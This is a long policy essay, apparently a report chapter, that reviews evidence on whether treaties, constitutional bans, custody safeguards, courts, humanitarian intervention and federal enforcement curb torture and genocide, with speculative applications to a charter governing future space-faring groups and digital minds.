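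Membership in the torture convention is weak evidence that a state complies with it. Powell and Staton, in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations*, counted breaches of the convention from 1987 to 2004. In an average year, 83% of states violated it, and 42% did so systematically. Among democracies, the figures were 77% and 30%. About 81% of states were already in breach in the year they ratified.

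Later evidence is also discouraging. Amnesty International said in 2014 that it had reported torture or other ill-treatment in 141 countries over the previous five years. Syria joined the Convention against Torture in 2004, but its government tortured detainees on an enormous scale until rebels overthrew it in December 2024. Russia has been bound by the convention since Soviet times, but nearly all the released Ukrainian prisoners of war whom UN monitors interviewed described torture in Russian custody.

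### Members compared with non-members

The legal scholar Oona Hathaway started the statistical debate with *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), which assembled data on 166 countries over nearly forty years. She used the US State Department's annual human rights reports from 1985 to 1998 to score torture in each country from 1 to 5 for each year. A country where torture was "widespread" or "routine" got a 5, and one with "some" or "occasional" incidents got a 3. The United States has no score because the State Department does not report on it.

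| Treaty | Average torture score, members | Average torture score, non-members |
|---|---|---|
| UN torture convention | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| Article 21 of that convention (optional) | 2.06 | 2.85 |
| Inter-American torture convention | 3.26 | 2.96 |
| African Charter on Human Rights | 2.99 | 2.65 |
| European torture convention | 1.86 | 1.67 |

The gap in the top row is small enough to be due to chance. Hathaway compared members of the three regional treaties only with other countries in the same regional organisation, and the members did worse. The only large gap in the members' favour is for Article 21, an optional clause that lets other member states file complaints.

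Averages can mislead, because rich and peaceful countries may both torture less and ratify more. Hathaway therefore estimated each country's expected score from its wealth, population, level of democracy, wars, dependence on aid and previous year's score, and tested whether members did better or worse than expected. In one version of the model, she also controlled for each country's permanent characteristics. Members of the torture convention tortured more than expected without this control, but membership had no reliable relationship with torture once she included it. Members of the Genocide Convention looked worse than expected only when she included this control.

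Hathaway ran many versions of the statistical models for many treaties, and hardly any of them showed members doing better, so this result does not seem to depend on one modelling choice. That matters because Hug and Wegmann (2012) blame some of the conflicting findings in this field on rather odd model specifications. Full democracies were a partial exception in Hathaway's results, since those that joined the Genocide Convention had better genocide scores than expected, though those that joined the torture convention had worse torture scores.

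Hathaway did not claim to have shown that treaties cause abuse. She pointed out that abusive governments might be more eager to join, or that monitors might learn more about members. She also suggested that joining could relieve pressure on a government, because foreign critics reward the announcement and seldom check what follows. That is plausible for particular governments, but later tests found hardly any evidence that ratifying brings a country rewards from abroad.

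### Why governments that torture join

Dictatorships that torture are more likely to join the UN Convention Against Torture than those that don't. Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, attributes this to how power is shared. In a dictatorship with one party or none, few people dare to oppose the regime, so it has less occasion to torture and no reason to make gestures against torture. Where a dictator allows several parties, some opponents go further than he will tolerate, and his police torture more of them. These parties can also press him for concessions, and in a summary on his blog, Vreeland (2010) describes joining the convention as a small one.

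Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) offer a darker explanation. Parties to the convention must prosecute suspected torturers or extradite them, so a dictator who signs has more to fear if he loses power. By signing and then torturing anyway, he shows his opponents that he will do whatever it takes to stay in power. Their model predicts that heavy torturers will sign more often, face less opposition afterwards and last longer in office. Consistent with the model, authoritarian governments that tortured more heavily in one year were more likely to sign in the next, and opposition fell in the states that signed and rose in those that didn't. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012) add that governments with a record of violations are more inclined both to sign and to ratify human rights agreements generally.

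These accounts disagree about whether the treaty is a concession to the opposition or a way to frighten it, but both imply that comparing members with non-members can be misleading. Suppose one dictatorship tortures 1,000 people a year and another tortures 200. The crueller one joins, and the treaty reduces its torture by a tenth. A researcher who then compares the two finds 900 victims a year in the member state and 200 in the other, so the treaty looks harmful even though it spares 100 people a year.

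Following one country over time avoids that mistake but can lead to another, because governments may join a treaty just after an unusually bad period, when torture would have fallen anyway, or just before a crisis they can see coming.

### Where the torture treaty seems to help

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons tried to separate the effect of ratifying a treaty from countries' reasons for ratifying it. She argued that treaties work mainly through people inside a country, who can cite them in court, organise around them and force subjects onto the political agenda, but who need both a motive and the means to do so. Citizens of stable democracies usually have the means but little to gain, since their rights are already fairly secure, while people under stable dictatorships have a strong motive but almost no means. Simmons found that ratifying the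 torture convention was associated with improvement chiefly in countries between these extremes, such as those moving towards democracy.

Powell and Staton treat domestic courts as the main enforcers of human rights treaties. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, conclude that treaties may be failing in the most abusive states, which need them most.

Simmons's result is easier to believe than a uniform effect would be, because it includes a mechanism and explains why earlier averages showed no effect. It weakens the case for a minimum rule aimed at fanatics, because a fanatical government with its own galaxies resembles the stable dictatorship far more than the unstable new democracy. A treaty might still help in shares where fanatics are a faction and their opponents can use the courts against them.

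### Whether better reporting hides an improvement

All these studies depend on reports of torture, and the people who write the reports have changed. Monitors now have more sources, visit more places and count more acts as abuse than they did in 1980. If T is the number of people tortured and d the fraction whose cases reach the monitors, the number on record is

R = Td

If a government cuts the number of people it tortures from 1,000 to 500 while the fraction of cases detected rises from 20% to 60%, recorded cases rise from 200 to 300, so a real improvement looks like a 50% deterioration. Joining a treaty can itself raise the fraction detected, because members send reports to a UN committee and activists know where to take complaints.

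In 2014, the political scientist Christopher Fariss built a model to correct for this. It allowed for the possibility that scores based on annual reports became stricter over time. It used records of specific events, mostly mass killings, as a fixed reference, since historians keep revising them and a massacre in 1975 should count as much as one in 2005. In the corrected estimates, respect for human rights had improved since the early 1980s, and the relationship between the torture convention and good practice turned from negative to positive.

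David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that the improvement came almost entirely from the data on killings. They replaced the scores for lesser abuses, including torture, with random numbers and got the same upward trend. When they let every indicator count similarly, the trend disappeared.

Standards have surely risen, as Fariss argues and the *Selmouni* judgment illustrates, but his critics are right that nobody can infer from a fall in massacres how much torture has fallen. The safest reading is that governments commit fewer mass killings than they did in the 1970s, that nobody knows the trend in torture, and that better reporting probably explains part of Hathaway's worst results.

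### Bans in national constitutions

A government that ignores a treaty might take its own constitution more seriously. In *The Failure of Constitutional Torture Prohibitions*, a guest post on a law professor's blog, Chilton and Versteeg charted constitutional bans on torture. About 84% of countries had one by then.

In *The Failure of Constitutional Torture Prohibitions*, the academic article behind the post, Chilton and Versteeg (2015) tried to address both main objections to earlier work. They used data corrected for biases in older measures of torture, and they accounted for countries' other constitutional commitments to deal with selection. They found no evidence that the bans had reduced torture by an amount that was statistically significant or large enough to matter. They got the same result with conventional data and methods.

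This finding is more disappointing than the treaty results because it held up after a correction for changing standards. It still doesn't prove that the bans do nothing. In an article for a general audience, Chilton and Versteeg accept that the data are flawed and that the bans may need more time. The study is also most informative about average countries, so a ban might help in a few places with determined judges without visibly changing the average.

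### What happens in the police station

In *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), Richard Carver and Lisa Handley worked with researchers in 16 countries to score the frequency, spread and severity of torture from 1985 to 2014. They compared the scores with more than sixty preventive measures, recording law and police practice separately. Torture fell in all 16 countries, according to a summary of the same title by the Association for the Prevention of Torture, which commissioned the study.

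Police practices in the first hours and days of custody had the strongest link to lower torture. It helped if the police told a detainee's family where he was and let him see a lawyer. Prosecuting torturers and sending independent monitors into places of detention were also linked to less torture, but complaints offices had no measurable effect of their own. APT reports a wide gap between law and practice and concludes that legal reform is only a first step.

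This fits the null result for constitutions. Police can keep torturing under an excellent constitution if nobody knows whom they have arrested. Secret detention cuts prisoners off from their families, lawyers and doctors, so a telephone call can help them more than a right they cannot claim.

The evidence that inspection visits reduce torture is weaker than supporters of the visits suggest. The Optional Protocol to the torture convention, adopted in 2002, lets a UN subcommittee inspect prisons and police stations and requires each member to set up a national body that does the same. The news agency UNB reported that the protocol had 96 parties after Bangladesh and Colombia joined. A new member has one year to designate its national body, which can keep visiting when the subcommittee cannot. But only two of the countries Carver and Handley studied had a working national body for even part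 of the period, and the study was not designed to evaluate these bodies. APT, which campaigns for the protocol, says the findings show that monitoring clearly reduces torture. That may well be so, but the findings mostly concern other kinds of monitors.

Petersen, a physician, argues in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture* that preventive measures depend on one another, so ranking them can lead governments to adopt the top item and neglect whatever makes it work. For example, an inspector who arrives unannounced learns little without an accurate register of detainees. Petersen also warns that pooling programmes of very different quality can hide the best ones. Carver and Handley left out ill-treatment that fell short of torture, but the line between the two is unclear enough for a government to exploit.

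Torture fell everywhere in the sample, so a common cause such as rising wealth or the end of the Cold War could account for part of the decline. A study of Mexico by Beatriz Magaloni and Luis Rodriguez (2020) avoids this problem. Mexico replaced its old criminal procedure, which relied heavily on confessions, at different dates in different places. Magaloni and Rodriguez used a large survey of prisoners to compare those arrested before and after the change. Prisoners arrested under the new procedure reported less torture, though it remained common, and militarised policing made it worse. The study relies on prisoners' own accounts, but those arrested before and after the change had similar reasons to exaggerate.

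### Torture that leaves no marks

Monitoring can also change the methods torturers use. In *Torture and Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Darius Rejali traced the history of what he calls clean torture, which includes electric shocks, near-drowning, forced standing, noise and sleep deprivation. These methods can be agonising, but they leave few scars that a victim could show a judge or journalist. Rejali found that police and soldiers from democracies such as Britain, France and the United States used them early and inventively, and argued that they did so because of public scrutiny. When human rights organisations began to monitor the rest of the world, authoritarian governments adopted the same methods.

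Victims of torture that left no scars were often worse off in one respect, because they had nothing to support their story. Counting scars would also have shown a great improvement. Rejali's evidence is historical and can't show how far scrutiny prevented torture and how far it only pushed torturers toward methods that leave no scars. It probably did some of each, since those methods take more care than a beating.

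Torturers can evade medical examinations by using methods that leave no bruises. Hiding abuse would be easier with digital minds, since a regime could train its victims not to show pain. Inspectors who relied on outward signs would then wrongly report that the ban was working.

### Genocide since 1951

The Genocide Convention came into force in January 1951. Cambodia, Iraq, Rwanda and Yugoslavia had joined it before the mass killings by the Khmer Rouge, the campaign against the Kurds, the slaughter of the Tutsi and the massacre at Srebrenica. The political scientist Barbara Harff (2003) examined 126 civil wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997, and found that 35 led to genocide or politicide. The convention does not cover politicide, which is the mass killing of people for their politics.

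Hathaway's figures show no consistent link between the level of killing and membership in the Genocide Convention. About half of the countries with no recorded genocide in a given year were members. Membership was 85% among countries at a low level of killing, under 10% at a higher level, and 47% where 64,000 to 128,000 people were killed. The rates vary this much mostly because genocide is rare, so a few long campaigns by the same governments can determine the rate for a whole category.

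Statistics will probably never settle whether the Genocide Convention has prevented genocides. Even if it had stopped one a decade, saving a vast number of lives, the effect would barely show in the data.

### Cases at the International Court of Justice

After the Bosnian judgment of 2007, states brought a growing number of genocide cases against one another.

| Case | Begun | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
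| Croatia v. Serbia | 1999 | In 2015 the court rejected both sides' claims for lack of proven intent |
| The Gambia v. Myanmar | 2019 | Order to protect the Rohingya in 2020; objections rejected in 2022; hearings on the merits in January 2026 |
| Ukraine v. Russia | 2022 | Order to suspend the invasion in 2022; most of Ukraine's claims excluded in 2024 |
| South Africa v. Israel | 2023 | Three emergency orders about Gaza in 2024 |
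| Nicaragua v. Germany | 2024 | Emergency order refused in 2024, but the case stayed open |
| Sudan v. United Arab Emirates | 2025 | Case removed in 2025 for lack of jurisdiction |

The Gambia's case against Myanmar widened access to the International Court of Justice. The Gambia is thousands of miles from Myanmar and had suffered no injury, but the judges held that every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in the others obeying it. A charter dividing distant resources would need that principle, because a regime that torments its own subjects does not injure its neighbours. The court also ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence years before it would hear the merits.

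Intent is difficult to prove in all these cases. Six Western governments intervened in the Gambian case and asked the judges to apply the test from the Bosnian judgment without making genocide nearly impossible to prove. On their reading, a state could not escape responsibility by offering an alternative explanation that no reasonable person would accept.

The Ukrainian case is unusual because Russia had justified its invasion partly by accusing Ukraine of genocide in the Donbas. The only part of Ukraine's case to survive in 2024 was its request for a ruling that it had not committed genocide. Fanatics could make the same accusation against their enemies, so a charter should let anyone so accused ask a court to clear their name.

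In the case over Gaza, the International Court of Justice ordered Israel to prevent genocidal acts and let in aid, and later to halt any offensive in Rafah that could destroy the Palestinians there as a group. These emergency orders do not decide whether Israel has committed genocide, which it denies. They are binding, but the court can't enforce them. Russia continued its invasion of Ukraine after the court ordered it to stop.

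Sudan lost because the United Arab Emirates had joined the convention with a reservation that excluded the court's jurisdiction. The judges therefore never considered whether the Emirates had armed the perpetrators of massacres in Darfur. Governments can make the same reservation to any treaty that lets them accept a ban without accepting a court's jurisdiction.

Canada and the Netherlands sued Syria at the International Court of Justice in 2023 under the Convention against Torture. That November, the court ordered Syria to prevent torture. The Syrian government fell about a year later for unrelated reasons.

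### Prosecuting individuals

The UN tribunal for Rwanda issued the first international conviction for genocide in 1998. A court in Cambodia convicted two surviving Khmer Rouge leaders of genocide in 2018, almost forty years after they lost power. The permanent International Criminal Court has a wider remit than these courts, but its reach is less certain because the United States, China, Russia and India are not among its roughly 125 member states. It can try crimes committed on a member's territory or by a member's citizens, and any others that the UN Security Council refers to it.

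The International Criminal Court has no police and relies on states to make arrests. Its first warrant for genocide, in 2010, named Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, who kept travelling to member states that declined to arrest him. The Sudanese army overthrew him in 2019 but held him in Sudan instead of handing him over. The Philippines did surrender its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, in 2025, on charges of crimes against humanity. It had left the court in 2019, but the court keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed while a state was a member. If a charter lacked that rule, a government could torment people and then withdraw when inspectors began to investigate.

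Prosecution may deter some offenders. Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons (2016) found that the International Criminal Court's activity was associated with fewer deliberate killings of civilians by some governments and by rebels who wanted other countries to recognise them. That group of rebels does not include fanatics who do not care what outsiders think. A ruler whom no one can reach inside his own galaxies also has less to fear from prosecution than Sudan's Omar al-Bashir did.

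### Telling sincere signatories from the rest

For countries that were at least moderately democratic, Hathaway calculated how many at each level of torture had joined the torture convention, and how many had also accepted complaints under Article 21. These figures are more useful to the drafters of a charter than any estimate of what treaties achieve.

| Torture score | Joined the convention | Accepted Article 21 |
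|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 49% | 42% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 8% |
| 5 (most) | 51% | 2% |

Signing the torture convention is no guide to whether a government tortures, but accepting Article 21, which lets other governments file complaints against it, is a strong one. The best-behaved countries accepted the article about twenty times as often as the worst. Hathaway found no sign that accepting it improved any government's behaviour, so the article seems to have sorted governments by how they already behaved. Nearly all the governments that accepted it also let individuals complain, usually in the same year.

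A charter could use the same filter before it distributes any resources. The most worrying groups would be those that sign a ban on cruelty but refuse inspection or reserve the right to ignore the judge. The filter would weaken if groups had to pass it to receive galaxies, because a fanatical group would then have a strong reason to accept inspectors and deceive them later. States in Hathaway's data gained very little by accepting complaints, so they had no strong reason to pretend.

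Average compliance is also the wrong measure for this purpose. If 99 of 100 actors kept a minimum rule, it would be exceptionally successful by the standards of human rights treaties, but the hundredth actor could still create more suffering than Earth has ever seen. The studies of treaties are least encouraging about that hundredth actor. The studies of prevention are more encouraging, but they describe prisoners who had relatives to notify and lawyers to call, and a mind that a regime created in order to torment it would have neither.

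## Case histories of intervention against atrocities in sovereign states

Victims with no court or lawyer to turn to may depend on outsiders willing to use force. The most brutal regimes have seldom fallen from within. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. But outsiders have stopped mass killing abroad mostly when they had other reasons to fight and little to fear from the government they attacked.

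### Non-interference and the duty to prevent genocide

States have made two promises that are hard to keep at the same time. Article 2 of the United Nations Charter prohibits them from using force against one another. It also bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except through Security Council enforcement measures. Under Article I of the Genocide Convention, states "undertake to prevent and to punish" genocide, which governments usually commit inside their own borders.

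The Genocide Convention does not say that a state may invade another to prevent genocide. Article VIII, which Refworld's *Prevention and punishment of the crime of genocide* reproduces, only lets a member ask UN bodies to take whatever action under the UN Charter they think appropriate. In the Bosnian case, the International Court of Justice held that states must do what they reasonably can to prevent genocide, but only within the limits of international law. A government that learns of a genocide in a neighbouring state must therefore act, but it can't lawfully send troops unless the Security Council agrees or it has a claim to self-defence.

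### The Responsibility to Protect

The Responsibility to Protect (R2P) was an attempt to reconcile the two promises. According to the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*, Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, asked in 2000 how the world should respond to another Rwanda or Srebrenica if humanitarian intervention was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty. The Canadian government set up a commission to answer him. Its 2001 report drew on the Sudanese diplomat Francis Deng's idea that sovereignty is a responsibility as well as a protection. A state must protect its own people, and if it can't or won't, the duty passes to other states.

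The commission would have allowed military force to stop large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing if the interveners had the right intention, had no peaceful alternative, used proportionate means and were reasonably likely to succeed. It wanted them to seek the Security Council's approval first, but also discussed what they might do if the Council failed to act.

Governments accepted a narrower version at a summit in 2005. Paragraph 138 of the UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome A/60/L.1* (2005) makes each state responsible for protecting its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. In paragraph 139, governments declare themselves "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, "on a case-by-case basis", when peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities "manifestly fail" to protect people from these crimes.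 The five permanent members kept their vetoes, and no particular state was obliged to send anyone.

The principle still has wide formal support. Global Issues' *Responsibility to Protect* (2025) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called it "an unfulfilled promise" on its twentieth anniversary. Most speakers at the General Assembly's debate in July 2026 reaffirmed it. However, the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026) reports that 20 of them, speaking for 68 states, complained of double standards, particularly over Gaza. France and Mexico have persuaded 118 states to support voluntary limits on the veto in cases of mass atrocity.

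The Security Council has become less able to agree. According to Security Council Report's *Mapping the Gap* (2026), it adopted 65 resolutions in 1999 and 44 in 2025, and the share adopted unanimously fell from 86% to 61%.

### Five cases

| Case | Deaths from the violence | Motives | Power and access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia, 1978–79 | 1.5–2 million from 1975 | Vietnam wanted to end border raids and remove a hostile neighbour | Much larger army, long land border | Regime fell in two weeks; Vietnam stayed until 1989 |
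| Rwanda, 1994 | 500,000–800,000 in about 100 days | Major powers saw few interests at stake and feared casualties | Overwhelming power; UN troops already there | UN reduced its force; Rwandan rebels ended the genocide |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 10,000 Albanians during the air campaign | NATO wanted to protect civilians, the region's stability and its own credibility | Control of the air, bases nearby | Serbian forces left after 78 days |
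| Libya, 2011 | About 1,000 before the intervention; under 10,000 to 30,000 in the whole war | Fear of a massacre in Benghazi, then regime change | Control of the air, coast close to NATO bases | Regime fell; a second civil war began in 2014 |
| North Korea since 2014 | Unknown; hundreds of thousands in prison camps over five decades | Outsiders condemn the abuses but fear war | Nuclear weapons, artillery near Seoul, Chinese support | No intervention |

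Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia probably saved the most lives of these interventions, although Vietnam did not claim to be fighting for Cambodians. It said it was defending itself against the Khmer Rouge, whose raiders had killed thousands of Vietnamese villagers. It invaded on 25 December 1978 with more than 100,000 troops and took Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979. Most governments condemned the invasion. China and the United States saw Vietnam as a Soviet ally, so they supported the Khmer Rouge's claim to Cambodia's UN seat, which the Khmer Rouge, and later a coalition that included them, held through the 1980s.

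No country had a reason like Vietnam's to intervene in Rwanda. Extremists killed ten Belgian peacekeepers on the first day of the genocide, and Belgium withdrew its contingent. The United States had lost 18 soldiers in Somalia six months earlier. On 21 April 1994, two weeks into the killing, the Security Council voted to cut the UN force from about 2,500 to 270. Its commander, Roméo Dallaire, believed that 5,000 well-equipped troops could have prevented much of the slaughter. The political scientist Alan Kuperman estimated that even a large American force, ordered to go as soon as Washington could have known what was happening, would have saved only about 125,000 of half a million Tutsi victims, because so many died in the first three weeks. The two estimates are fairly consistent, since Dallaire was thinking of troops in place near the start.

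NATO attacked Serbia in 1999 without the Security Council's approval, because Russia and China would have vetoed it. Gareth Evans, who co-chaired the 2001 commission, is too generous when he writes in the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *When Is an Illegal War Morally Defensible?* (2026) that the campaign was proportionate, effective and wholly motivated by genuine concern for civilians. NATO governments also worried about their credibility, and most of the killing took place after the bombing began, when Serbian forces drove more than 800,000 Albanians out of Kosovo. High-flying planes could do little to stop men with rifles. NATO bombs also killed about 500 civilians. The outcome was still much better for the Albanians than permanent expulsion, since nearly all the refugees soon went home. Well over 100,000 Serbs and Roma then fled reprisals.

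The Security Council authorised force in Libya by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. NATO went well beyond protecting Benghazi and kept bombing until rebels had overthrown and killed Muammar Gaddafi. According to Encompass' *The Responsibility to Protect 20 years on*, Russia and China came to regret not using their vetoes.

Kuperman argues that Gaddafi was close to winning when NATO intervened, and that the intervention made the war last about six times as long and kill at least seven times as many people. His estimate assumes that Gaddafi's forces would not have massacred people in Benghazi. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that Western governments had overstated that threat, but nobody can know what the troops would have done.

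### Deterrence as a shield for abusive governments

North Korea is the closest parallel to a share of resources controlled by fanatics. In 2014, a UN commission led by the Australian judge Michael Kirby found that the country's government was committing crimes against humanity, including murder, enslavement and torture. The commission estimated that political prison camps held 80,000 to 120,000 people. It asked the Security Council to refer the case to the International Criminal Court, but the Council has not done so because China and Russia oppose a referral.

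The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *R2P References in United Nations General Assembly Resolutions* (2025) quotes a resolution of December 2025, which recalls that the commission of inquiry urged North Korea's leadership to ensure that perpetrators are prosecuted. Governments were therefore still appealing to the accused leadership eleven years after the inquiry.

North Korea's economy produces only about $30 billion a year, less than 2% of South Korea's output, but the regime may spend a quarter of that $30 billion on weapons. Even before its first nuclear test in 2006, North Korea had enough artillery within range of Seoul to do enormous damage if it were invaded. A small, poor actor can therefore protect itself against far stronger ones if it can do enough damage before it loses.

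Other cases suggest the same pattern. In 1999, the year of the Kosovo campaign, Russia began its second war in Chechnya, where it shelled the city of Grozny to rubble. NATO did not consider bombing Russia, which had thousands of nuclear warheads. Evans writes that the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026 because it was relatively weak.

Interventions may make later ones harder by giving every regime that fears them a reason to arm. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003, and after NATO attacked it, North Korea's foreign ministry said the West had tricked Libya into disarming.

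A fanatical regime in space might not need such weapons if space favours defence over attack. It could also deter rescuers by threatening to torment more minds if anyone approached.

### Whether intervention reduces killing

Matthew Krain (2005) studied genocides and politicides from 1955 to 1997 and found that military interventions tended to slow or stop the killing only if they challenged the killers directly or helped their victims. Impartial interventions had no reliable effect. Reed Wood, Jacob Kathman and Stephen Gent (2012) studied civil wars more generally and found that governments killed about 40% more civilians when outsiders supported rebels, probably because weakened governments turned to harsher methods.

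The two studies are compatible. A government that kills civilians to win a war may kill more when it is losing, while one that is already trying to exterminate a group has less room to get worse. Fanatical regimes are more like the second kind, so Krain's result is more relevant to them.

Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon (2013) found that in African civil wars, larger UN contingents of troops and police were associated with fewer killings of civilians. But peacekeepers usually need the host government's permission, so this finding is of little help when that government is doing the killing and won't let them in.

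All of these studies share a problem, which is that interveners choose their cases. Let D be the difference in average deaths between crises with an intervention and crises without one. Then

D = E + B

where E is the effect of intervening and B is how much deadlier the first group would have been anyway. Suppose the crises with an intervention average 30,000 deaths and the others 20,000, so D is 10,000. If the first group would have averaged 50,000 deaths without help, B is 30,000 and intervention saved 20,000 lives per crisis. If it would have averaged only 15,000, B is −5,000 and intervention cost 15,000 lives per crisis.

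Researchers can adjust for things they can measure, such as the size of each army, but unmeasured differences between cases may still bias their estimates in either direction. Interveners may respond to the worst emergencies, which makes intervention look harmful, or choose weak opponents who would soon have fallen anyway, which makes it look useful. The data also include hardly any attacks on well-armed regimes, so researchers can't use them to tell what would happen if someone tried to rescue North Korea's prisoners. Killings that never happened because a government feared intervention are also missing from the data.

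### Walzer's threshold

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer starts from a strong presumption against intervention, because a people has a right to settle its own political disputes, even if the result is a dictatorship. He thinks intervention is justified when it has a reasonable expectation of success and responds to acts "that shock the moral conscience of mankind". He has massacre and enslavement in mind, not ordinary repression.

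Michael Walzer does not require intervening states to have pure motives. His best example in 1977 was India's 1971 invasion of East Pakistan, which stopped the Pakistani army's killings but also weakened India's main rival. He later approved of Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia. In 2011 he opposed the attack on Libya, arguing that Rwanda would have met his standard but Libya did not.

Walzer's threshold for war is higher than the threshold for breaking the minimum rule. A government that ran a single torture chamber would break the rule but would not give its neighbours grounds for war. This gap is sensible because war is the most destructive means of enforcement. A charter could therefore use inspections and fines for small breaches and reserve force for very large ones.

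His presumption against intervention is much weaker when a government creates minds in order to torment them, because that government can't claim that outsiders are interrupting a people's struggle to govern itself. Others living under the government may still have that claim, so the case for shutting down its torture chambers is stronger than the case for replacing the government.

### Objections to intervention

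Critics have long feared that powerful states would use humanitarian language as a pretext for intervention. The United Nations' *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly* (2026) records Cuba's complaint that nobody has clearly settled who decides when the responsibility to protect (R2P) applies. The Iran war revived this objection. Iran's government had killed at least thousands of protesters in January 2026, and some commentators thought R2P had made an attack easier to justify.

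In *The Responsibility to Protect and the War Against Iran* (Project Syndicate, 2026), the philosopher Peter Singer and Savita Pawnday reply that Washington mainly claimed self-defence, and that R2P requires the Security Council's approval. Both points are true but don't fully answer Cuba. Requiring approval prevents abuse only if states obey the requirement, and NATO's supporters had already argued in 1999 that a good enough cause could excuse acting without approval. A court's finding that atrocities are under way, made before anyone attacks, would be a better safeguard than judging the attacker's motives, because a test of motive would have condemned Vietnam.

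Selective intervention is harder to defend. It weakens deterrence, because a regime with powerful allies can expect to be left alone. But inconsistency alone does not make a rescue wrong, since having abandoned the Tutsi is no reason for outsiders to abandon other victims.

Intervention can also widen a war. China invaded northern Vietnam in February 1979 to punish the country for overthrowing the Khmer Rouge, and tens of thousands of people died in a month. In June 1999, Russian troops reached the airport in Kosovo's capital before NATO did, and a British general refused an American order to block them. These dangers are a reason to require good prospects of success before intervening, which would rule out attacking most nuclear powers whatever they did.

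The disorder that followed the Libyan war has probably discredited intervention more than any argument has. How much disorder is acceptable depends on what it replaces. The Khmer Rouge killed more than a thousand people a day for almost four years, so even the long guerrilla war that followed their overthrow was a great improvement. Gaddafi's Libya was a repressive state with a fairly high standard of living, and the ten years of intermittent civil war that replaced it were worse.

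Kuperman adds that the hope of rescue can encourage rebels to provoke atrocities, as he thinks some did in Kosovo. This objection would not apply to minds imprisoned on a regime's computers, since they can't start a rebellion.

### What a prior agreement would change

The researchers who drafted the universal law give four reasons why outsiders may leave a fanatical regime alone: the cost of acting, a lack of motivation, the norm of sovereignty and alliances of convenience. One way to combine these reasons is to say that an outside power will intervene if

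wpV + G > C + N

where V is the suffering at stake, p is the chance of stopping it, and w is how heavily the outsider weighs strangers' suffering against its own losses. G is what it gains for itself, C is the cost of fighting, and N is the price it pays for violating sovereignty. In Cambodia, G was large. In Rwanda, V was enormous but w was tiny. In North Korea, C outweighs everything else. An alliance with the regime makes G negative.

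A prior agreement would do most to reduce N. If every group received its share on condition that it obeyed the minimum rule, enforcing the rule would break no promise of non-interference. The agreement could also deny the accused and its allies a veto, and make consent to inspection permanent. Permanent consent would fix a weakness seen in UN peacekeeping. Security Council Report found that missions have closed since 2020 more because host governments withdrew their consent or particular Council members had other priorities than because conditions improved.

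A prior agreement would do less to motivate intervention. Walzer calls intervention an imperfect duty, meaning that somebody ought to act but nobody in particular has to. An agreement could name an enforcer and fund it in advance, which the 2005 summit did not do. But the responsibility to protect (R2P), which that summit adopted, was also a prior agreement, and it did not make governments care more about strangers.

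Some alliances of convenience with cruel regimes would also survive a rule against cruelty. The UN Charter already forbids members to assist a state against which the UN is taking enforcement action. Russia nevertheless bought shells from North Korea for its war in Ukraine, in breach of Security Council sanctions, and in 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored those sanctions. Groups dividing space would have an advantage if they signed early, before they knew which cruel regimes they might later need as allies.

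An agreement signed after a regime has armed itself would hardly change C. Groups can share the expense of a campaign. If 50 members would each pay up to 5 units, they could fund a campaign costing 100 units by paying 2 each. But they can't share retaliation, because it falls on whichever member the regime chooses to hit, so each will hope that another goes first. To keep the cost down, the agreement would have to limit weapons before any group takes possession of its share.

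## Case histories of federations enforcing rights against their members

Federations can enforce rights without going to war, because their members have already accepted a common authority. So they are a better model than independent states for a charter that gives each group its own share and binds every group to a minimum rule. But a common authority may take a long time to use its powers. The United States promised Black citizens the vote in 1870 and did not keep that promise across the South until after 1965.

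### Tools of a central authority

The basic tool is supreme law, which overrides any conflicting law a member makes. Many federations let people sue their own state in a central court to enforce it. The centre can also send its own officials to do what local officials refuse to do, or withhold money until a member obeys. If that fails, it may be able to send troops. A union without troops can suspend a member's votes or expel it.

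Although the European Union and the Council of Europe are not full federations, they are useful cases because groups spread across many galaxies would probably form a similarly loose union rather than a single country like the United States. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has 46 member states and oversees the European Court of Human Rights.

### Reconstruction and its collapse

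After the Civil War, the American government used most of these tools at once. Three constitutional amendments abolished slavery (1865), promised everyone the equal protection of the laws (1868) and forbade states to deny anyone the vote because of race (1870). According to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Political Participation* (1968), Congress put the South under military rule in 1867, and the army registered more than 700,000 Black voters within a year. Southern states sent 14 Black members to the House of Representatives. Congress also made it a federal crime to stop people from voting.

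Opponents of Black suffrage responded with terror. In Louisiana, they killed or injured over 2,000 people in the few weeks before the 1868 presidential election. In 1873, a white militia killed dozens of Black men at Colfax in the same state, many after they had surrendered. Federal prosecutors won three convictions, but the Supreme Court overturned them in *United States v. Cruikshank* (1876). It held that the Fourteenth Amendment restrained state governments and did not protect citizens from one another. That left Louisiana to punish the murderers, which it had no intention of doing. A minimum rule that bound only governments would likewise fail to cover cruelty by private groups.

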